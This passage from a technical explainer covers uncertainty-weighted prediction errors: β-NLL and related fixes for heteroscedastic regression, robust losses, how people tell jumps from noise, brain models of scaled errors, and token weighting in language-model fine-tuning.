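Under gradient descent, the mean therefore moves towards the outcome in proportion to e/σ², so each error e is weighted by 1/σ². The variance rises when it is smaller than the squared error and falls when it is larger, so over many similar inputs it settles at the average squared error for those inputs.

For a single error of 3, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5. Raising the variance to 9 lowers the loss to 1.60, but raising it to 100 increases the loss to 2.35. The network can reduce the effect of an error by predicting more noise, but the logarithmic term adds more to the loss as the predicted variance grows.

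Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, called this effect learned attenuation. Nobody has to label the training examples as noisy or clean, because the network infers the noise from its own errors. For example, they expected a network estimating distance from a photograph to predict high uncertainty for a featureless wall and low uncertainty for a textured scene with strong perspective lines. Inputs with high predicted noise have less influence on training, which also limits the harm from wrong labels. In their experiments on labelling scenes and estimating distance, modelling uncertainty improved performance by 1–3% over ordinary networks.

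Kendall and Gal also showed that a network can learn the noise in the inputs it has seen, but that its noise estimate doesn't identify inputs unlike the training data. Identifying those requires an estimate of model uncertainty. In terms of the Kalman gain, the weight 1/σ² includes the observation noise R but not the uncertainty P in the current estimate, so the loss can't give an observation more weight when the network has had little training on that kind of input. A later section covers similar weights in reinforcement learning, where they apply to errors in estimated value.

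### When a poor fit looks like noise

The missing P causes a problem during training because the predicted variance follows the squared errors, whatever their cause. If the network predicts badly because it hasn't yet learned some part of the data, the variance there rises just as it would for real noise, and the error weight falls.

Suppose two points both have an error of 3, and the network predicts a variance of 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The pull on the mean is 3/1 = 3 for the first point and 3/9 = 0.33 for the second. The smaller pull is correct if the second point really is noisier. But if the network just hasn't learned to predict the second point, that point gets a ninth of the first point's correction when it needs at least as much.

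The imbalance then grows because, as the favoured point's error shrinks, so does its predicted variance, which increases its weight. Once the variance equals the squared error, the pull is e/e², or 1/e, so the largest corrections go to the points the network already predicts best. For example, the pull is 0.33 for an error of 3 and 10 for an error of 0.1.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the failure on an easy problem. ("Heteroscedastic" means the noise varies with the input.) They trained a network on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With the ordinary squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still hadn't fitted the whole curve after 10 million. The result held across different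 random starts, optimizers and network designs.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a predicted variance large enough to cover the rest of the wave. This state is fairly stable because errors above and below the line cancel, so training does little to bend it. When the network began to follow the curve, it started from the left, and the predicted variance there fell sharply. A flat prediction over a full wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while the noise variance is only 0.0001, so a well-fitted point can have 800 times the weight of a badly fitted one.

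Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often the network sees each point. Weighting an error by 1/σ² has the same average effect on the mean as sampling that point in proportion to 1/σ². In their example, uniform sampling gave each point a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the weighting lowered the effective probability to about 1 in 100,000 for points in the badly fitted region.

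The neglected points can be the ones that matter most. In a task called ObjectSlide, a model had to predict how an object would move after an agent's action. When trained with the NLL, the model fitted the easy cases very accurately but assigned high variance to a set of difficult ones, which captured the important physical interactions.

### The β-NLL correction

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each example's NLL by σ²ᵝ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. They call the result β-NLL. The multiplier changes the slope with respect to the mean from −e/σ² to −e/σ²⁽¹⁻ᵝ⁾. Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, while β = 1 trains the mean exactly as the squared error does and still produces a variance. The two points with errors of 3 show the difference:

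| β | Error weight | Pull when the variance is 1 | Pull when the variance is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/σ² | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1/σ | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Training has to treat the multiplier as a constant, which programmers call stopping the gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by changing the multiplier. With β = 1, for example, the multiplied loss is ½σ² ln σ² + e²/2. If the gradient included the multiplier, the variance would settle at about 0.37 for every input, however large the errors were. The multiplier also makes the loss a poor measure of quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original NLL.

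Giving noisy points more weight makes estimates less precise when the noise is real. Suppose a learner averages two measurements of the same quantity, with noise variances of 1 and 9. Inverse-variance weights give an average with a variance of 0.9. The weights for β = 0.5 give 1.125, and equal weights give 2.5, which is worse than discarding the noisier measurement. A β of 0.5 therefore keeps most of the benefit of inverse-variance weighting while greatly reducing how much hard-to-learn points are down-weighted.

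The table shows some of Seitzer and colleagues' test results. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. The log-likelihood measures how much probability the model gave to the outcomes, so higher is better.

| Task | RMSE, NLL | RMSE, β = 0.5 | RMSE, squared error | Log-likelihood, NLL | Log-likelihood, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
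| Yacht data | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| Robot picking and placing | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |
| Depth from photographs | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3776 | −4.52 | −7.50 |

The correction cut the error on ObjectSlide by two thirds and improved both measures on the robot task. It roughly doubled the error on the yacht data, a small dataset where results varied a lot between runs. On the depth task, it made the mean slightly more accurate but the stated uncertainty considerably worse.

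Across 12 standard datasets, including the energy and yacht data, no method achieved a reliably lower squared error than training on the plain squared error. Inverse-variance weights should in theory make the mean more accurate, but the gain from weighting by a learned variance was too small to detect in these tests. A builder therefore has little reason to use learned-variance weighting for accuracy alone.

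Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5 and adjusting it for the task. A lower β is appropriate if the high-variance points are mostly outliers, and a higher one if they are difficult cases that the model has to get right. They also found that losses based on Student's t-distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does, often gave better log-likelihoods. On the robot task, one such loss reached a log-likelihood of 30.44, but its RMSE was 0.00117, about a fifth higher than with β = 0.5.

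### Other remedies and newer evidence

Other researchers restrict the variance directly. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) uses regularization, which penalizes large network parameters and so favours smoother functions. In a sine-wave experiment, the network couldn't learn both the mean and the variance when the penalty was the same for both. Penalizing the variance more strongly solved the problem. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) suggests keeping the logarithm of the variance within a fixed range to stop the variance growing too much early in training.

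*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a useful test that compares a network's predicted mean with that of an equally powerful network trained to predict only the mean. Its method passes the test by training the mean on the squared error and preventing the variance's training from changing the layers that the two outputs share. However, those layers may discard information the variance needs. For example, if one input determines the mean and another determines only the noise, the shared layers may discard the second because it doesn't help predict the mean.

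Alternatively, the network can output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which determine the mean μ and variance σ². *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that this makes training more balanced but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

The failure may be less common than these remedies suggest. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecular properties, ages from photographs and tables of data. They generally didn't see the failure when they trained until the mean stopped improving. The NLL and β-NLL gave similarly accurate means, with β-NLL slightly ahead on most tasks. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers stopped training too early, when the NLL on held-back data was best but the mean was still poor.

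Early stopping can't explain the poor fit to the sine wave, which persisted after 10 million updates. Network size is a more likely explanation. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better on that problem, and Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training point. Builders whose model is small, or whose data has a difficult region, should still check for the failure by comparing their model's predicted mean with that of a network trained on squared error.

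Jordahn and colleagues did find a different problem, which arises when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. As e approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance becomes 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so training keeps shrinking the variance towards zero. The network then predicts almost no uncertainty on new data, where its errors are much larger. The predicted variances still tended to rank the inputs correctly, so multiplying them all by a factor estimated on held-back data restored a sensible scale.

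The paper's own method leaves the error weights unchanged. It trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes it, and then fits simple variance estimates to the network's errors on data held back from training. On one molecular energy target, this gave a test NLL of −3.46, compared with −2.86 for β-NLL (lower is better), even after the β-NLL variances were rescaled. On another target, as few as 200 held-back examples were enough to beat the jointly trained networks. β-NLL did better on California house prices, scoring 0.43 against 0.52.

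The need for held-back data also limits how much β-NLL can reduce overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL on networks that estimate the unknown parameters behind an observation. With β = 1, the log-likelihood on test data improved by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the gap between standard training and cross-fitting, and the network remained overconfident. Cross-fitting estimates the variance from errors on examples that weren't used to train the mean. Changing the weights can't replace this step, because the network still learns the variance from training errors, which are too small.

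Forecasting work such as *Halo* (2026) still uses β-NLL, and *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, treats it as a standard method to beat. A more radical successor reverses the weighting. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, propose a method called DUO for data in which some outcomes are rare. It multiplies the squared error by

1 + w × σ,

where w is large for rare outcomes and small for common ones. As in β-NLL, training treats the weight as a constant. With w = 1, the two points with errors of 3 and variances of 1 and 9 get pulls of 6 and 12, so the badly fitted point now receives the larger correction.

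Zhou and colleagues tested DUO on estimating people's ages from photographs. For ages with fewer than 20 training examples, the average error fell from 13.4 years with the squared error to 9.9 with DUO. For ages with more than 100 examples, it rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0. Part of the improvement came from a separate component that organizes the network's internal representation of the images. Without it, the error on rare ages was 10.8. A method that corrects for rare ages without predicting variance had a slightly lower error of 9.7, but DUO did better on two other measures of error. The main comparison doesn't include β-NLL.

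The Kalman gain shows when DUO's reversal makes sense. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for high predicted variance, a blurred photograph and an age with few examples. Blur is noise, which should lower the weight, but a shortage of examples is model uncertainty, which should raise it. DUO raises the weight in both cases. The factor w limits the harm for common ages, but a blurred photograph of an 80-year-old still gets more weight than a sharp one.

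For most builders, it is safest to train the mean on the squared error or with β = 0.5, and to estimate the variance on held-out data. Full inverse-variance weights are worth using when separate evidence shows how noisy each observation is, such as an instrument's specification or repeated measurements of the same case. Variation between repeated measurements is noise regardless of how well the model fits.

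### Scaled errors in models of the brain

Animals also need to learn from rewards that vary by chance, and neuroscientists have asked whether brains scale prediction errors by uncertainty. In 2022, Möller, Manohar and Bogacz, in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, proposed a model that tracks the mean reward m and its standard deviation s. It divides each prediction error by s to get a scaled error δ, then updates both estimates:

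new m = old m + a × δ

new s = old s + b × (δ² − 1)

Here a and b are learning rates. If m is 20, s is 5 and a reward of 30 arrives, δ is 2. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the mean rises by 2 and the standard deviation by 0.03. When s is correct, δ² averages 1, so s stops changing on average.

The model divides by the standard deviation, rather than the variance used in the argument so far, because the true mean can drift. When it does, noisier observations also leave the learner less sure of its estimate, so P grows with R and partly offsets R's effect on the Kalman gain. If the drift has a standard deviation of 1 per step, the gain settles at 0.18 when the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and at 0.064 when it is 15. Dividing 1 by the noise standard deviation gives close values, 0.20 and 0.067. The approximation is poor when the noise standard deviation is 1, giving 1 instead of 0.62.

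In simulations with drifting rewards, the model predicted about as well as the best fixed learning rate at each noise level above 1. At high noise, it did nearly as well as the Kalman filter. Unlike the filter, it didn't need the noise level in advance, but Möller and colleagues still had to set *a* to match the drift.

The evidence for scaling comes from recordings of dopamine neurons, whose activity is thought to signal errors in reward prediction. Tobler, Fiorillo and colleagues showed monkeys pictures that predicted 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml of juice, with the juice delivered half the time. The prediction error on delivery is half the amount of juice, so it is ten times as large for the biggest reward as for the smallest, but the neurons' responses didn't grow with the reward.

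Dividing the prediction error by the standard deviation of the reward explains this result. If a reward is delivered half the time, its standard deviation is half its size, and so is the error when it arrives, which makes the scaled error 1 for every amount. Dividing by the variance instead would make the response to the smallest reward ten times the response to the largest. Scaling by the range of rewards would also explain the result, but it would not explain a later finding by Rothenhoefer, Hong and colleagues. They compared two sets of rewards with the same mean and range but different standard deviations, and the same prediction error produced a stronger dopamine response when the standard deviation was smaller.

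These recordings support the scaling, but they don't show how the brain computes it. Möller and colleagues propose that the computation uses two pathways in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The difference between the pathways' connection strengths encodes the mean, and the sum encodes the standard deviation. Dopamine alters the activity of both pathways, which inhibit the dopamine neurons, and in the simulated circuit this loop carries out the division within tens of milliseconds. The mechanism is consistent with several known properties of these cells. The model also predicts that animals familiarized with large and small rewards will learn equally fast from both, which an experiment could test.

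Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues model a different brain region, the upper layers of the cortex, in *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits*. They start from the same NLL slope and so divide errors by the variance. In their circuit, one type of inhibitory cell subtracts the prediction from the incoming signal, and another divides the result by the variance. The simulated cells learned the prediction and the variance from touches to a mouse's whiskers, with different sounds indicating more or less variable touches. The circuit then adapted quickly to a new average when the touches were consistent and fluctuated less when they weren't.

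All of these results come from simulation. According to *eLife*'s assessment, the model relies on many assumptions and has not yet been compared directly with data. Some earlier recordings are compatible with it. In macaques, for instance, cells that were probably inhibitory fired more when uncertainty was high, as the model predicts for the cells that perform the division. The recordings don't establish that the macaque cells perform this division.

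The simulated circuit also has the problem that Seitzer and colleagues found in artificial networks. When the average touch suddenly changes, the large errors excite the cells that represent variance, which then suppress the errors the circuit needs to learn from. Wilmes and colleagues compensate by making the error cells respond more than proportionally to large differences.

A two-level version of the circuit includes the missing P. It weights the incoming signal by σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₛ²), the Kalman gain in other symbols, where σₚ² is the variance of the prior expectation and σₛ² is the variance of the signal. If the average touch often changes, σₚ² rises and the circuit gives more weight to new signals. Wilmes and colleagues suggest that a third type of inhibitory cell, which responds to surprise, could signal a change by suppressing the cells that divide the error, which would increase the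 error's weight. The next section covers experiments on how well people distinguish such changes from noise.

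## Deciding whether a large error is noise or a real change

The Kalman gain doesn't depend on the size of the error. With a gain of 0.2, an error of 10 moves the estimate by 2 and an error of 1,000 moves it by 200. This proportional response is best if both the noise and the quantity's own changes follow normal distributions. But real data also contain misplaced decimal points, which should move the estimate less than the gain implies, and real quantities sometimes jump, which should move it more.

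### Capping the influence of large errors

Robust statistics offers several ways to limit the harm from bad observations. Its main tool is the influence function, which describes how an observation's effect on the estimate changes with its error. For the methods below, this function is proportional to the slope of the loss, and dividing it by the error gives the error weight. Let u be the error divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

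Peter Huber's loss for an error u is ½u² when |u| is at most a threshold k, and k|u| − ½k² when it is larger. An error's influence therefore grows with its size up to k, then stays at k.

John Tukey's biweight gives the largest errors no influence at all. Its influence function is

u(1 − (u/c)²)² for errors up to c, and 0 beyond c.

The loss itself rises to c²/6 and then stays flat.

A third method replaces the normal distribution with the Student's t-distribution mentioned earlier. Its negative log-likelihood, without a constant, is ½(ν + 1) ln(1 + u²/ν), where a smaller ν means that large errors are more common. The influence function is

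(ν + 1)u/(ν + u²).

The error u multiplied by its weight, (ν + 1)/(ν + u²), rises until u reaches √ν and then falls towards zero without reaching it. The t-distribution describes observations that each have their own unknown noise variance, and the weight is the expected inverse of that variance once the learner has seen the error. A large error is evidence that the observation was noisy, so it lowers the weight.

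The table compares the influence functions, using common settings for k and c and a ν of 4.

| Error in standard deviations | Squared error | Huber, k = 1.345 | Tukey, c = 4.685 | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.35 | 0 | 0.48 |

All three methods need an estimate of the noise that outliers haven't inflated. Suppose five readings are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30. Their ordinary standard deviation is 9.0, which puts the 30 only 1.8 standard deviations from the average of 14, so it hardly looks unusual. Statisticians often use the median distance from the median instead, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. This gives a noise estimate of 1.48 here, and with it Huber's method estimates the center as 10.5, the Student-t method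 as 10.1 and Tukey's as 10.0.

Classifiers can treat wrong labels in a similar way. The University of Edinburgh's *A robust logistic regression model*, a set of teaching notes, assumes that each label has a small probability ε of being random. If the classifier gives the observed label a probability σ, the label's error weight becomes

1/(1 + ε/(2(1 − ε)σ)).

The weight is the probability that the label is genuine. With ε = 0.01, a label that the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 99%. The weight falls to 66% when the classifier's probability is 0.01 and to 2% when it is 0.0001.

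### What the cap costs when the noise is normal

Huber's usual threshold of 1.345 standard deviations caps the influence of about 18% of good observations when the noise is normal, but this reduces precision only slightly. For large samples, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the average squared influence divided by the square of the influence function's average slope. At this threshold the two averages are 0.710 and 0.821, so the variance is 0.710/0.821² = 1.05 times that of the ordinary average. The method therefore needs about 105 observations to match the precision of an ordinary average of 100, which statisticians call 95% efficiency.

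A threshold of 1 gives 90% efficiency, and a threshold of 2 gives 99%. Tukey's biweight reaches 95% with c = 4.685, which is why this value appears so often in statistical software.

The benefit can be far larger than this loss. Suppose one reading in ten has ten times the usual standard deviation. The variance of the ordinary average is then 10.9 times what it would be with clean data, while the variance of Huber's estimate is about 1.4 times as large. The 5% loss is worth accepting for a builder who can't rule out bad readings.

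Tukey's biweight can also ignore a real change permanently. Suppose a learner's estimate is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the quantity moves to 30 and stays there. Every new reading is about 20 standard deviations from the estimate and has no influence, so the estimate stays at 10. Huber's method would move the estimate steadily towards 30, and the Student-t method would move it slowly at first. Practitioners therefore usually start Tukey's method from a median or a Huber fit, but that doesn't help if the estimate was right at the start and the quantity changed later.

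### When the world jumps

Whether a learner should give a large error less weight or more depends on how the predicted quantity changes. In a random walk, the quantity moves a little at every step, and the Kalman filter suits this case. In a change-point process, the quantity stays constant for a while and then jumps to an unrelated value. After a jump, the old observations are useless, and the learner should start again from the new observation.

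Suppose a learner is tracking a direction in degrees. As long as nothing unusual happens, its errors have a standard deviation of 10 and its gain is 0.2. On one reading in 16, on average, something unusual happens and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an error e came from an unusual event is

q = (h/360)/(h/360 + (1 − h)f(e)),

where h is 1/16 and f is the density of the normal distribution.

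If the unusual events are faulty readings, the learner should ignore the reading with probability q, so its gain is 0.2(1 − q). If they are jumps, it should move all the way to the new reading with probability q, so its gain is q + 0.2(1 − q).

| Error | Probability of an unusual event | Movement if such events are faults | Movement if such events are jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.8% | 2.0° | 2.1° |
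| 20° | 3% | 3.9° | 4.5° |
| 30° | 29% | 4.2° | 13.1° |
| 40° | 93% | 0.5° | 37.8° |

When the error is 40 degrees, the learner is equally sure that something unusual has happened whether readings are sometimes faulty or the direction sometimes jumps. But it should move its estimate by half a degree in the first case and by almost the whole error in the second. The learner can't tell from the size of the error which case applies.

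If both faults and jumps occur, the learner has to wait for the next reading to tell them apart. A second reading close to the first makes a jump much more likely, because independent faults would rarely produce similar readings. Capping errors in the meantime is reasonable, although the learner will then take longer to adjust to a real jump. A later section measures this delay.

### How people tell jumps from noise

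Sixty people took part in two online experiments that compared jumps with drift. On each of 1,500 trials, a participant placed a paddle on a ring to catch the next beam from a star. The beams scattered around an average direction with a standard deviation of either 10 or 30 degrees, and the scatter switched between these levels with a probability of 1/16 per trial. For 30 participants, the average direction jumped by at least 90 degrees, also with a probability of 1/16 per trial. For the other 30, it drifted on every trial in steps with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The experimenters told each group whether to expect jumps or drift, but not how often or how far the direction would move.

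They measured the learning rate as the paddle's movement divided by the prediction error. The learning rate rose steeply with the size of the error in the group that faced jumps. It stayed fairly level in the group that faced drift, except after very small errors, when both groups often left the paddle where it was. For errors of equal size, both groups moved the paddle less when the beams scattered more widely.

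The experimenters also ran two Bayesian models on the same sequences, one that assumed jumps and one that assumed drift, and correlated the models' learning rates with each participant's. The jump model matched all 30 participants better in the first experiment, but only 3 of the 30 in the second.

Participants could also choose a wider paddle, which caught more beams but earned half as many points per catch. Their choice of paddle showed how much scatter they expected. They used the wide paddle more often for about two observations after a jump in direction, and for nearly ten after an increase in scatter. They could therefore tell the two kinds of change apart, even though both produce large errors. The drift model couldn't, and after a jump it behaved as if the noise had increased, as the simulated cortical circuit described earlier did.

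These results show what people can do when they know what kind of change to expect. The experiments didn't test whether people can work out the kind of change on their own. Jumps of at least 90 degrees are also easy to spot when the scatter is 10 or even 30 degrees.

Two earlier studies of drifting quantities disagree about how noise affects learning, possibly because they told participants different things. Piray and Daw (2024) found that people learned more slowly when observations were noisier, while Pulcu and Browning (2025) found that they learned faster. Only Piray and Daw had told participants that the quantity moved on every trial. Participants who weren't told this may have allowed for jumps, and noisier observations produce more errors that look like jumps.

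People respond less well to large errors that turn out to be noise than to those that reflect a real change. *Formalizing the Function of Anterior Insula in Rapid Adaptation* (Bossaerts, 2018) discusses an experiment in which participants predicted the location of a moving target. The target sometimes moved a long way, then stayed there in one condition and returned on the next trial in the other. After such a movement, participants underreacted slightly when the target stayed, with a learning rate about 80% of the best possible rate, but overreacted heavily when it returned, with a learning rate about three times the best rate.

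Bossaerts proposes that people correct their learning rate by noticing whether successive errors have the same sign. Someone building a learning system can use the same check. If a quantity jumps by 20 and the learning rate is 0.2, the next errors are about 20, 16 and 13, and the repeated sign shows that the rate is too low. If a single faulty reading is 20 too high and the learning rate is 0.8, the estimate rises by 16 and the next error is about −16, and the change of sign shows that the rate is too high. The check doesn't use probabilities from the learner, so overconfidence can't distort it, but it requires at least one more observation.

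### Protecting a confident belief

A learner often has to decide which of its beliefs to revise after an error. Suppose a person has learned that food A causes an allergic reaction, then eats A with a new food, B, and has no reaction. She could conclude that A is safer than she thought or that B prevents the reaction.

According to many theories of learning, people learn most about whichever cue made the larger prediction error. Here that cue is A, because A predicted a reaction and B predicted nothing. In 2020, Spicer and colleagues proposed a different rule, which they called theory protection: people attribute a surprising outcome to the cue they are less confident about and keep their more confident beliefs unchanged.

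Four follow-up experiments tested this rule with letters as cues. Participants first learned that A led to an outcome. They then saw A together with B, whose effect was uncertain, and no outcome followed. In every experiment they learned more about B than about A, although A had the larger prediction error. This was true even in two experiments where B had no apparent prediction error of its own.

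Those two experiments also addressed an objection based on a proposal by Holmes and colleagues (2019). Participants' answers may not be proportional to what they have learned, so equal amounts of learning about A and B could change their answers by unequal amounts. Prediction error could then explain the original results, given a suitable conversion from learning to answers. The last experiment measured confidence before A and B appeared together, and its results supported theory protection over both this proposal and an earlier prediction-error account.

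Theory protection looks like stubbornness, but the Kalman filter follows much the same rule. If the prediction is the sum of the two cues' effects, and the learner's uncertainties about them have variances P₁ and P₂, each cue's share of the error is

P₁/(P₁ + P₂ + R) and P₂/(P₁ + P₂ + R),

where R is the noise variance. With P₁ = 1 for A, P₂ = 8 for B and R = 1, A absorbs a tenth of the error and B absorbs eight tenths. This is sensible if the confidence in A is justified. If P₁ is too small because the learner is overconfident, the same rule blames B for A's mistakes, and the false belief about A survives.

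### Trapped priors

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a more extreme case in his 2021 essay *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality*, drawing on work on mental disorders by Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues. A prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, and Alexander's main example is a person with a phobia of dogs. When she meets a dog, her experience combines what she senses with what she expects. If her expectation is strong enough, even a friendly dog feels terrifying, and the meeting then seems to confirm her expectation. Alexander uses this to explain why therapists start with mild exposure, such as a small dog at a distance, and suggests that political and religious beliefs can get stuck in the same way.

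An obvious objection is that Bayes' rule doesn't produce such a trap, since a friendly encounter should make a person at least slightly less afraid, however afraid she was. The trap arises only if she counts her prior twice, first when it affects how she perceives the encounter and again when she combines that perception with the prior.

Suppose she rates the danger of dogs at 10, but every dog she meets is a 2. Her gain is 1/10 at the first meeting, 1/11 at the second and so on, as if she had already met nine dogs that were each a 10. If she counts her prior once, her rating falls to 9.2 after one meeting and to 2.7 after a hundred.

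If she experiences the first dog as a 9.2, the blend of 10 and 2, and treats that as raw evidence, her rating falls only to 9.92. Each meeting now closes a fraction k² of the gap instead of k, where k is the gain. Because k keeps shrinking, the total drop is limited, and her rating never falls below 9.2 however many friendly dogs she meets.

If the gain stays at 1/10, the belief still changes, but slowly, and closing half the gap takes 69 meetings instead of 7. So in this example the belief is permanently trapped only if there is both double counting and confidence that grows more than the meetings justify. Alexander suggests that a belief can grow stronger after contrary evidence, but for that to happen here, she would have to misread a friendly encounter as a hostile one.

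Beliefs can also stay the same for simpler reasons. People who fear dogs tend to avoid them, so they may collect little evidence. If an encounter is peaceful, they can preserve the belief by crediting something else, such as the lead or the owner. Resisting contrary evidence is also often reasonable. A physicist who hears about a working perpetual-motion machine should suspect a mistake or a fraud. An observer who sees only that a belief barely moved can't tell whether it is trapped or well supported.

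The idea is still useful to people who build machine learning systems, because a system can also count its prior twice if it uses its own predictions to clean, label or weight its data and then trains on the result.

### Improbable tokens in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model raises this problem at every token. If the model assigns a very low probability to the next token in an example answer, that token may be a mistake, an arbitrary choice of words, or something the model needs to learn. The logarithmic loss produces the largest corrections at such tokens. Since 2025, many researchers have tried giving these tokens less weight.

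Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) in *On the Generalization of SFT*. DFT multiplies the logarithmic loss at each token by p, the model's probability for that token, and treats the multiplier as a constant during training. The error weight is therefore p, as with the plain loss described earlier.

The argument for multiplying by p is based on a comparison with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Mathematically, ordinary fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning in which reproducing an example earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.5 would earn 2, and one with 0.01 would earn 100. Multiplying by p makes every reward equal to 1.

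Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five test sets rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.2% with DFT. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. The gain was much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, a weaker model, which averaged 3.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7% with DFT.

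*Beyond Log Likelihood* compared the logarithmic loss with the plain loss, which gives improbable tokens low weights. The low weights helped on mathematics but prevented any learning of unfamiliar puzzles. Li and colleagues also tested the logarithmic loss after dropping every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.2%, slightly better than with the plain loss. In a smaller model, the least probable tenth of the tokens caused most of the harm from the logarithmic loss. But for languages with little training data, the logarithmic loss again did better than the plain loss.

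### Confident conflicts

The probability of the correct token alone doesn't show whether a model is uncertain or confident in a different answer. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 might have spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens or given 0.95 to a single other token. DFT assigns a weight of 0.05 in both cases.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The method multiplies the logarithmic loss by the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. In the example, the weight is 1 when the model is undecided and about 0.07 when it strongly prefers another token.

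Diao and colleagues call tokens with both low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". For instance, a model might predict "ball" where the example has "truncated icosahedron". In a pilot test, they removed tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, which nearly eliminated the loss of general skills that fine-tuning usually causes.

They then fine-tuned three models on about 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger model. The table shows average scores on mathematics and on general tests of knowledge, instruction-following and language understanding.

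| Model and test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

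Models trained with entropy-adaptive fine-tuning learned almost as much mathematics as those trained with the ordinary method and kept more of their general skills. The 32-billion-parameter model is the best evidence because it had the most to learn, and it still gained 21.7 points with entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, compared with 22.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B gained only about one point with either method, so it provides little evidence about whether the weighting blocks learning. Further tests on medical questions and software tool use have the same limitation, since ordinary fine-tuning gained only about a point there too.

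DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics for all three models, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. The training data may explain the difference. An improbable token is more likely to be worth learning when the example solutions are correct and come from a stronger model.

Confident conflicts also contain useful information. When Diao and colleagues gave no weight to the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its score before fine-tuning. A small weight therefore worked better than none, which is a reason to prefer Student-t weights here, since they stay above zero for large errors while Tukey's fall to zero.

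Entropy doesn't fully separate noise from model uncertainty either. Diao and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that the model has something to learn, but a model may also spread its probability because several words would fit equally well. Their method gives these arbitrary choices full weight.

A more serious limitation is that the method protects whatever the model is confident about. Diao and colleagues say it isn't suitable for correcting outdated facts and can preserve false beliefs when a model is confidently wrong. Such a model has something close to a trapped prior, because its confidence in an error reduces the weight of the examples that would correct it.

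### Revising less and claiming more

Down-weighting improbable tokens can also make a model more confident. In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out that if each round of DFT reaches its best solution, it multiplies the model's current probabilities by the frequencies in the data and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the data continue a sentence with "therefore" 60% of the time and "so" 40% of the time, and the model starts by giving them 50% each. After ten rounds, it gives "therefore" a probability of 98%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%.

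Their measurements during real training were consistent with this. DFT quickly concentrated probability on the model's first choice and moved the model further from its starting point than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also finds that DFT drifts and that this makes training unstable. Its remedy, as *PriFT* (2026) describes it, is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

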